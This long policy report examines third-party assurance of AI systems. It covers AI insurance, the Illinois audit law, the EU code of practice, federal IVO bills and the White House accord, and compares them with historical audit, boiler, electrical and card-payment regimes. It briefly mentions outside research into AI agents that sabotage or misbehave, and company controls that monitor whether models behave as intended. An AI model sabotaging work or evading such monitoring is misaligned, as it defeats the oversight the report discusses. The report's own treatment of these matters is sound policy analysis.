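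Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In September 2026, Beazley confirmed that its cyber policies cover losses to which AI contributes (Beinsure, *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage*, 2026). CFC then added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026).

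Many companies probably don't know whether their insurance covers AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a September report which found that most insurers' policies still didn't address AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, said in November that most companies hadn't bought AI-specific policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports Kenneally's figure that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that figure, but if it is roughly right, an ordinary security review is a poor basis for pricing AI cover.

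An exclusion creates demand for assessors only if a good assessment gets the cover back, because the exclusion itself applies to careful and careless companies alike. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in August no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaced the excluded cover. A company looking for a replacement therefore had to turn to the less regulated specialist market.

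### How an insurer can use an assessment

Suppose an insurer covers AI agents against a loss of $1 million. Half the agents are well made and have a 1% chance of causing a claim each year, while the other half have a 5% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it expects to pay out $30,000 a year per policy and has to charge at least that. Developers of the well-made agents have expected claims of only $10,000 a year, so many of them may decide not to buy. The insurer would then be covering mostly the riskier agents and would have to raise its price.

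If an assessor passed every careful developer and no careless one, the insurer could charge those who passed $10,000 and those who failed $50,000, before its own costs and profit. It could also refuse to cover those who failed, limit what it pays them or require them to fix problems first. If a quarter of the careless developers also passed, expected claims in the certified group would rise to $18,000, and the largest discount the insurer could offer from the average price would shrink from $20,000 to $12,000. An insurer therefore has a direct financial interest in how strict the assessor is, unlike most readers of a certificate.

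Faults that affect many customers at once are harder to insure. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 3% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, the insurer can expect about 30 claims, or $30 million. If they all run on the same model and one fault triggers every claim, the insurer owes $1 billion. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which a badly calibrated vision system passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

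Assessing each product separately does little about this risk. The insurer would also need to know how reliable the underlying model is, and might have to limit how many policies it sells for products built on any one model. In time, frontier developers could come under some pressure too, because application developers would have a reason to prefer a well-assessed model if insurers charged less for products built on it.

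### What assurance has bought so far

The clearest benefit so far is access to insurance. According to Stan, customers who use an agent certified under AIUC-1 get cover through Lloyd's against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. ElevenLabs also says its certification made insurance available for the agents its customers use. Armilla has offered a policy backed by Lloyd's insurers since 2025. It assesses a model before covering it, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse.

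The evidence that insurers offer discounts is much weaker. No insurer seems to have published a price reduction for AI developers that hold a certificate, so the $3,000 in the earlier invoice-agent example is an assumption. Explicit cover like Beazley's and CFC's could reduce demand for certificates if insurers offer it without asking for one.

### Can insurers cover a catastrophe?

The worst risks from frontier models are probably uninsurable. Insurers price risks from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. A single event could cost more than the insurers involved could pay. A developer also has little reason to buy enough cover, because it can't lose more than it owns. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused $500 billion in damage, it would go bankrupt whether or not it had $1 billion of insurance.

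Even some non-catastrophic risks are now too large for the insurance market to cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims by authors.

Ordinary operating risks are common enough for insurers to learn from and small enough to cover, and testing can plausibly reduce them. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. Insurers could make tests for false answers and data leaks routine even if they couldn't cover a pandemic.

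Insurers could succeed in covering everyday AI errors and still be unable to cover catastrophes. Governments can take on part of a catastrophic risk. In the United States, nuclear operators buy a limited amount of private insurance and share further losses through an industry pool, and the law caps their total liability. A similar scheme for AI could make outside assessment a condition of joining, but it would require legislation.

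### Which developers feel the pressure

The pressure is strongest on application developers that sell agents to many large companies, especially in finance, law, healthcare and software. Their customers have purchasing departments that can refuse a supplier, and the developers often have competitors willing to get certified first. Even without cheaper insurance, these developers could realistically gain the savings on customer reviews and the extra contracts in the decision rule.

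Makers of consumer apps face much less pressure from customers, since few individuals ask to see an audit report. So do companies that build AI only for their own staff, and small suppliers whose few customers are content with a questionnaire. Someone who downloads a model's weights for free may have no contract with its developer, and so no easy way to demand anything.

Frontier developers face pressure from customers mainly when they sell to businesses. Large customers can ask them for security reports and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but seem to have had little to do with METR's work on the pace of Anthropic's research or SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models. A company that refuses a new model until an outsider has assessed it may have to use an older one while its competitors move ahead, and few purchasing departments will accept that to prevent harm to people outside the company.

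## Laws and public commitments that call for outside assessment

Customers have little reason to pay for checks that protect other people, but governments can require these checks, reward developers that get assessed, or persuade developers to promise assessments publicly. So far, most such measures for frontier developers in the United States have been promises or proposed laws, though Illinois has a law that requires an audit starting in 2028. The European Union already expects outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions.

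| Instrument | Who it covers | What the assessor checks | Assessor and timing | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance with the law and with the company's own safety framework | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
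| EU code of practice (in force) | Signatories, for models with "systemic risk" | The model's risks | Independent evaluators, before release, with exceptions | A summary, if necessary | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU rules on high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Makers of AI for sensitive uses and regulated products | Conformity with the AI Act | Often the maker itself; an official assessor for some systems | For most sensitive uses, an entry in an EU database | Same as above |
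| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the company's own framework | Independent auditor, yearly | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Licensed IVO, at least every six months | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
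| White House accord (pledge) | Six companies | Whether safety controls work | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | Nothing specified | None |

### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to MeriTalk, it had passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The larger companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. Roughly, these are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Each year, an independent auditor must report whether each of these larger companies has "substantially complied".

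A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that scores above 20% on a test of help with biological weapons, and another sets its limit at 80%. If both keep their promises, both pass the audit, although the second company may release a far more dangerous model. An auditor who said that 80% was too high would be judging adequacy, which Illinois does not require. A third company might promise only that it "may" consult outside experts, and so could hardly fail. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that several developers' existing frameworks contain wording this vague.

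The law requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the company's internal use of its models. But the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each one. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep its promises vague. If it later weakens them, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

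Even so, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and gives the auditor unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under it. An auditor would therefore have the right to compare the public and private versions of a risk report, as METR did by invitation at Anthropic.

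The state will see less than the auditor because a developer may redact trade secrets and security details before sending the report to the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result.

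The first audits may be thin because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, leaving little history to examine. The law requires publication within 30 days of the company receiving the report but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also give auditors useful practice.

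### California and New York ask for disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an audit. The RAISE Act originally did, but according to the NYU Stern Center, legislators dropped the requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

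California requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The disclosure helps customers and journalists notice which companies don't use outside evaluators, but it doesn't give them an evaluator's findings to rely on.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. Only one of the three states has made that move, which makes this more a forecast than a description. But developers will have to post the Illinois audit reports on their websites, so a hospital in Texas could read them too. A developer may follow a federal regime instead of the Illinois one only if the state has found that regime substantially equivalent, and equivalence requires an independent third-party audit, among other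 conditions. Congress could still override the state law.

### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes a model poses such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, but the duties still apply to it, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

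Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company may skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable reference model. It may also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

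The exception for safer models should rarely apply to a developer's flagship, which is usually more capable than any model before it. The exception for failed searches is more worrying because some risks have so few assessors. A developer could offer a short test window and poor access, then truthfully report that no suitable assessor had applied. Even so, the code is firmer than the developers' own promises of outside evaluation "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible", because it requires signatories to show that they looked for an assessor.

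The European Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties underlying the code since 2 August 2026. Developers send detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office but publish summaries only where necessary, so customers may learn little about an evaluation even though regulators can read all of it.

### Which high-risk systems may assess themselves

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, which matter more to application developers. Makers of systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other sensitive uses on the Act's list may check their own compliance without an outside assessor. Like New York City's law on hiring tools, the Act covers application developers, but it mostly leaves them to first-party assurance for these uses.

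Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the main exception on the list. Their makers may assess the systems themselves only if they fully apply official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, they need an official assessor, called a notified body. AI that is a safety component of a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which often already involves a notified body.

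EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. If the standards are delayed again, more makers of biometric systems will need an outside assessor because they will have no standard to apply.

### Licensed assessors and the safe-harbour bargain

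Some legislators prefer to reward assurance rather than require it. In one version, a government licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), developers volunteer for assessment, and those that pass get some protection in court. An early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The governor signed a later version in September 2026, together with the law creating a register of AI auditors.

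Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia's SB 384 told officials to study the feasibility and effects of an IVO system, with results due in November 2026. The bill imposes no requirements on developers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from someone at Fathom, which helped develop the IVO idea, mentions bills, studies and pilots from California to Connecticut. A pilot like Connecticut's is a sensible first step because it can show whether developers volunteer, and what assessors find, before a state changes anyone's right to sue.

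The case for a safe harbour is that it gives developers a reason to volunteer for assessment. A careful developer can't be sure how a jury will view its precautions, and a certificate from a licensed assessor would reduce that uncertainty. The state also gets assessments without employing the assessors.

The objection is that developers may get legal protection in return for a shallow check. As an illustration, suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing harm for which it would have to pay $200 million. A thorough assessment costs $900,000 and halves the chance of harm. A superficial one costs $100,000 and changes nothing about the product. Suppose also that a safe harbour halves what any certified developer can expect to pay for harm. The table gives the developer's total expected cost in each case.

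| | No safe harbour | With safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Superficial assessment | $2.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Thorough assessment | $1.9 million | $1.4 million |

The safe harbour makes a superficial assessment cheaper for the developer than a thorough one, which would otherwise be the cheapest choice. This doubles the chance of harm, and victims would also recover less.

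This happens only if superficial assessors can get a licence, so the bargain depends on whoever grants and revokes licences. Gujarat's certified auditors are a reason for caution. A state could also weaken the protection, for example by presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care but letting a plaintiff prove otherwise, and by withdrawing the protection from a developer that hid information from the assessor. Legislators would have to judge how much protection they can remove before developers stop volunteering.

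### The federal bills

Two federal proposals would make review by independent verification organizations (IVOs) compulsory. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that IVOs would review both whether developers followed their own frameworks and whether their safeguards were adequate. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would certify the IVOs, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

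The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this provision, according to King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with a narrower bill.

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It went to two House committees and does not appear to have had a floor vote. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has introduced many AI bills but made limited progress towards enacting them.

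The bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, in wording that closely follows the Illinois law. The auditor would not need a licence. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge adequacy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the second process in detail. The IVO would send its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the findings before the government saw them. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the fixes were good enough. If new information later undermined a favourable conclusion, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. Illinois's yearly audit does not deal with findings that go out of date in this way.

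An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, initially for up to 45 days, and violating the order could cost $10 million a day. Of the American proposals here, this one comes closest to letting an outside finding stop a release, though only in an emergency. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* goes further and argues for mandatory vetting, through either CAISI or IVOs, before a model reaches the public.

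It is much less clear how an IVO should judge adequacy. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that means comparing averages, a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass as long as its expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. Many people would find that risk outrageous. An IVO would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which safety testers have no special training to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

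King, who supports the bill, considers this flexibility its greatest virtue, because Congress would not write today's technical standards into law. He expects IVOs to compete on expertise and reputation. They may also compete on leniency, since each developer would choose its own IVO. To discourage this, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. King also wants Congress to close a gap in the thresholds, because a developer that had spent well over $10 billion but had no revenue yet would escape both kinds of check.

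The bill's safe harbour protects assessors but not developers, who could still be sued. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over any catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This is much broader than the protection for good faith and best practice that Brundage and colleagues suggest. It may be needed to persuade small organisations to take on the work, but it would leave losing a licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness.

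Developers would instead get relief from state rules, because the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on them concerning outside audits, safety disclosures or incident reports for catastrophic risks. King reads this as covering new state laws. Lawyers could argue over whether Illinois's audit requirement counts as new, since the state enacted it in 2026 but the audits start in 2028.

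### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire an auditor without waiting for Congress. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

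- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure problems get fixed.

This sensible structure is similar to the one in banks and gives the auditor access to the board. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

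The accord originally had no deadlines. A federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, it met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce technical controls, all by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a softer commitment that each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January.

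Under those dates, the auditor would be in place a month before the standards it would presumably audit against. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was supposed to assess whether the controls worked, but the December statement says the companies will hire someone "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing models, reviewing procedures or something else. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The published commitments also don't specify which models the auditor must examine, how much access it gets, whether anyone outside the company will read its report, or what happens if a company misses a deadline. Desai's complaint that the accord doesn't define independence still applies.

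As of early December, none of the six seems to have named an auditor under the accord. Anthropic already has METR staff working inside the company, but it is unclear whether that counts as hiring an external auditor, because METR takes no payment and has mostly studied research speed, sabotage and misbehaving agents. Nvidia has a much smaller public record of outside safety assessment to build on.

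The pledge could still have some effect, because six companies have accepted the same public deadline and anyone can check whether they have announced an auditor. But a company could fulfill the pledge by signing a contract for a small project just before the deadline, which would be adoption only in the weakest sense, at least until a report was published.

### What the companies say and what they lobby for

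OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company's policy now focuses on passing a series of similar state laws.

This is a change for OpenAI, which in 2024 opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly independent compliance audits from 2026. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then concluded that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill also contained liability provisions and other requirements that companies disliked, so a company could oppose it without opposing audits. The Illinois law is also easier for developers to accept because it mostly holds them to promises they wrote themselves.

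OpenAI has since published a blueprint for a federal law that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the audits and several other requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet. A company can safely support a requirement that nobody will be able to enforce for years. The blueprint would be more convincing if OpenAI also proposed who should develop those methods and by when.

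Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord for the company, but he is also a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Although the money is Brockman's own and the group objects to much more than audits, its campaign may still make legislators wary of proposing an audit requirement. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. This spending is more consistent with the company's stated position, though Anthropic already has the most outside assessment and would have to change less than its rivals if such assessment were required.

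Google and Meta did not join the other two companies in endorsing the Illinois law. Both belong to NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed it along with the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, though the groups' positions may not reflect those of Google and Meta. The groups argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center calls this argument weak, given how long companies have to prepare and how modest the audit is.

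The accord weakens the argument. Illinois gave developers almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit requirement. In the accord, Google and Meta agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor within four weeks, although the supply of auditors had hardly changed since July. However, the accord lets the companies decide what the auditor examines and whether to publish the result.

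## Industries in which outside assurance became standard

The trade groups that opposed the Illinois law said AI had too few auditors and no agreed standards. Several older industries had much the same problems at first but still made outside checks routine. Investors, insurers, card networks and corporate customers applied most of the pressure, and any laws usually came late.

### Company accounts

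By the early twentieth century, managers ran large American companies on behalf of shareholders who could not inspect the accounts. Investors who fear that managers will waste or take their money pay less for shares, so an honest manager can gain by hiring an outsider to check the accounts. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examined how many companies did so, using software to find auditors' statements in the annual reports of 1,528 American public companies up to 1940.

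In 1900, fewer than 30% of the companies had an auditor. By 1933, about 80% did, although no general federal law required it, and the companies paid for the audits themselves. The economist George Benston had earlier found higher rates among companies on the New York Stock Exchange, with 82% of 333 companies in 1926 and 94% of 508 in 1934.

Audits became more common after accounting scandals, and unaudited companies began adopting them faster from 1929, the year of the stock market crash. In April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange started asking companies that wanted a listing to commit to yearly audits.

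Federal law came last, with the Securities Act of 1933 requiring audited accounts from companies selling new shares. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which by December 1934 required audited annual reports from companies traded on exchanges. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of companies with an auditor by at most eight percentage points. Measured by market value, the effect was somewhat larger, at about 10% of the market, because a few of the companies that had lacked auditors were large.

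The evidence that compulsory audits helped investors is weak. After the mandate, companies that had to hire an auditor saw no significant change in their market value, or in how easily investors could trade their shares, compared with companies that already had one. The mandate might have raised trust in the whole market, which this comparison would miss, but Bourveau and colleagues think that less likely. Shares in companies with voluntary audits were easier to trade, perhaps because companies that wanted outside investors chose to be audited. These comparisons don't measure how much fraud auditors prevented, and Enron's later collapse showed that a routine audit can fail badly.

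The 1933 Act also let investors sue auditors for negligence. The Act guaranteed accountants more work, but the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* describes them as unenthusiastic, because they feared penalties for misstatements and too much government control. Officials had considered using federal auditors, or at least licensing private ones, until leading accountants dissuaded them.

Audits spread before there was an official standard for them. Auditors worked from textbooks and from rules that their profession drew up with the stock exchange, and the American Institute of Accountants (1934) published its correspondence with the exchange on the subject. Around the time the SEC was created, auditors' statements grew about 50% longer and much more alike. Auditors had once vouched for a company's financial position, but now they gave only an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted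 principles. This change sped up in 1932, after a New York court case had exposed auditors to claims for gross negligence. AI assessors who fear lawsuits could narrow their conclusions in the same way.

### Steam boilers

High-pressure steam boilers powered nineteenth-century factories and often exploded. Britain recorded 104 explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Better record-keeping explains part of the rise. In the United States, a boiler exploded almost every four days in the 1850s, and Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* says most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God.

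Factory owners were the first to pay for outside checks. In 1855, 271 steam users around Manchester formed an association that charged £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler. Its inspectors could only give advice. William Fairbairn, the engineer behind it, wanted both to prevent boiler explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association refused to offer insurance, which it thought would make owners careless. Rivals began selling inspection and insurance together in 1859, and the association lost so much business that it began offering a similar guarantee in 1864.

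Even so, boiler inspection did not become routine in Britain. In 1870, private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000–200,000 boilers, and some witnesses told Parliament that the owners who paid for inspection were already the careful ones. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down. Owners often bought a token amount of cover, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not inspect. An AI insurance policy with a low limit would likewise give the insurer little reason to inspect closely.

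Bartrip concludes that the association's inspections almost certainly delayed government action. The inspection bodies also lobbied against compulsory inspection, and the law Parliament passed in 1882 required only inquiries after explosions. Voluntary schemes such as the White House accord could similarly delay AI legislation.

American insurers made more progress with boiler inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 on the theory that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections and the insurer a reason to do them well. It had 2,500 boilers in its care by 1869, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. In the company's early days, a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of coverage would have paid about $40 a year.

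American boiler insurers spent about half of all premiums on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper marking the industry's fiftieth year. Thirteen companies were then selling boiler insurance. Over the previous ten years, inspectors had found about 1.7 million defects, slightly more than 10% of them dangerous. Most factory owners would rather prevent an explosion than be paid after one, so inspection was much of what they were buying.

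Massachusetts made boiler rules compulsory after an explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton on 20 March 1905 and killed 58 people. Design World reports that the rules became state law in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first full boiler code in 1915. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes protests from railway managers, who wanted separate rules, and from a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade who called the code propaganda for state control.

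Under the usual American system, an insurer's inspection certificate now counts as proof that a boiler meets the rules. St. Louis was an exception. It required a licensed engineer on site rather than periodic inspections, and the city considered this arrangement safer. Outside experts questioned the city's approach after a fatal explosion there in 2017, according to Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017), though one explosion can't show which system works better.

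Boilers became safer, but it is hard to say how much inspection contributed. Boiler deaths in Britain fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 in 1885, even though factories used far more steam power. In the same period, manufacturers switched from wrought iron to stronger steel and improved their riveting, and an 1880 law made employers liable for more injuries. In the United States, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites the Hartford company's count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, fourteen years after the company opened.

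Fitch says that good inspections lowered the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims. Boiler underwriters had an interest in saying so, but they were also spending half their income on inspections, which they would have had little reason to do if inspections did nothing. Fitch also notes that locomotive boilers, which were mostly uninsured, had a very bad record until a federal commission began to oversee their design and inspection. Explosions then fell noticeably, although the figures covered only a year or two.

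### Electrical goods

Fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity in the 1890s. The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 had miles of untried wiring close to flammable walls, and insurers considered refusing to cover it. They hired a young electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the site, and then issued the policies. The next year, Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire station, with three assistants and funding from fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers. The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), carried out 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000.

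Much of this history comes from Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised and admiring account. It describes how UL began putting labels on approved products in 1906 and stopped relying on insurers' funding in 1917. From then on, manufacturers paid for the tests, whether or not their products passed.

Manufacturers paid UL for its assessments, but UL had several protections against leniency. Panels of outside experts with no business interest in the products had to approve its findings. Its inspectors returned to factories to check that goods on the production line matched the sample that had passed. UL also prided itself on not advising manufacturers whose products had failed, whereas AIUC helps applicants prepare for its AI certificate. Around 1916, about half of the products submitted to UL failed. A strict assessor can evidently attract paying clients if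 the readers of its reports insist on them, as fire insurers did with UL because they would have to pay if a bad product caught fire.

UL issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923, nearly thirty years after the laboratory opened. The National Fire Protection Association built UL's results into its model codes, which gave builders and electricians a reason to choose labelled products. UL Standards & Engagement reports that building codes in nearly every US state now require smoke alarms certified to a UL standard. Federal rules also require a recognised laboratory, such as UL, to approve many electrical products used at work.

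Retailers added a check on goods that no code covers. For example, Amazon requires hoverboard sellers to show that their products meet the standard UL wrote after a series of battery fires. A retailer that sells thousands of products can't test each one, but it can easily ask for a test report.

UL's history credits the organisation with preventing thousands of deaths and injuries but offers no comparison to support this. UL Standards & Engagement cites a figure that a working smoke alarm cuts the risk of dying in a fire by 51%, but this is evidence that smoke alarms save lives more than evidence that certifying them does.

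UL's first test report, in 1894, also shows that certification can miss a product's dangers. UL correctly found that asbestos paper was fireproof but not a good electrical insulator. Nobody had asked it to test whether the fibres were harmful to breathe. UL and other fire experts then helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, where it saved people from fires but later killed people who had breathed in the fibres. An AI assessor who tests only for cyberattacks and biological weapons could similarly approve a model that does harm in a way nobody has thought to test.

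### Card payments

A thief who copies card numbers from a shop's computers can use them anywhere, and the banks that issued the cards often bear the loss. So the shop has too little reason to protect the numbers. In 2004, the major card companies agreed on a common set of security rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS).

The card networks imposed PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard, by contract. They bind the banks that process card payments, and those banks bind the shops. Shops pay for their own compliance, and those that don't comply can be fined or lose the ability to take cards. The largest shops need a full yearly assessment, usually by an approved third party, while most small shops provide only first-party assurance by filling in a questionnaire about themselves.

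Contracts made security assessments routine much faster than they made good security practices routine. *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study* (Dissent, 2010) describes a report by Verizon, a telecoms company that also carries out PCI assessments, which found that only 22% of organisations complied when its assessors first examined them. Violino (2015) reports that 80% of businesses failed an interim check between their yearly assessments. Many companies seem to have met the standard for their assessment and then stopped complying.

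Two Verizon findings suggest that compliance with the standard reduces breaches. Verizon reported in 2010 that organisations that had suffered a breach were 50% less likely to comply. Vijayan (2015) describes a later Verizon finding that no breached company in its study was fully compliant at the time. If a fifth of companies comply on any given day and compliance makes no difference, about a fifth of the breached companies should have been compliant, so finding none is some evidence that compliance helps.

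However, investigators who know that a thief got in will search until they find the gap, and they rarely search as hard at a company that hasn't had a breach. The council that runs the standard argues that a fully compliant company can't suffer a breach, so any company that does can't have complied. On that reasoning, no breach could ever count against the standard. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing data on some 40 million cards from it. If the council is right, either the assessor was wrong or Target stopped complying almost at once. In both cases, the assessment gave little assurance to a bank that relied on it.

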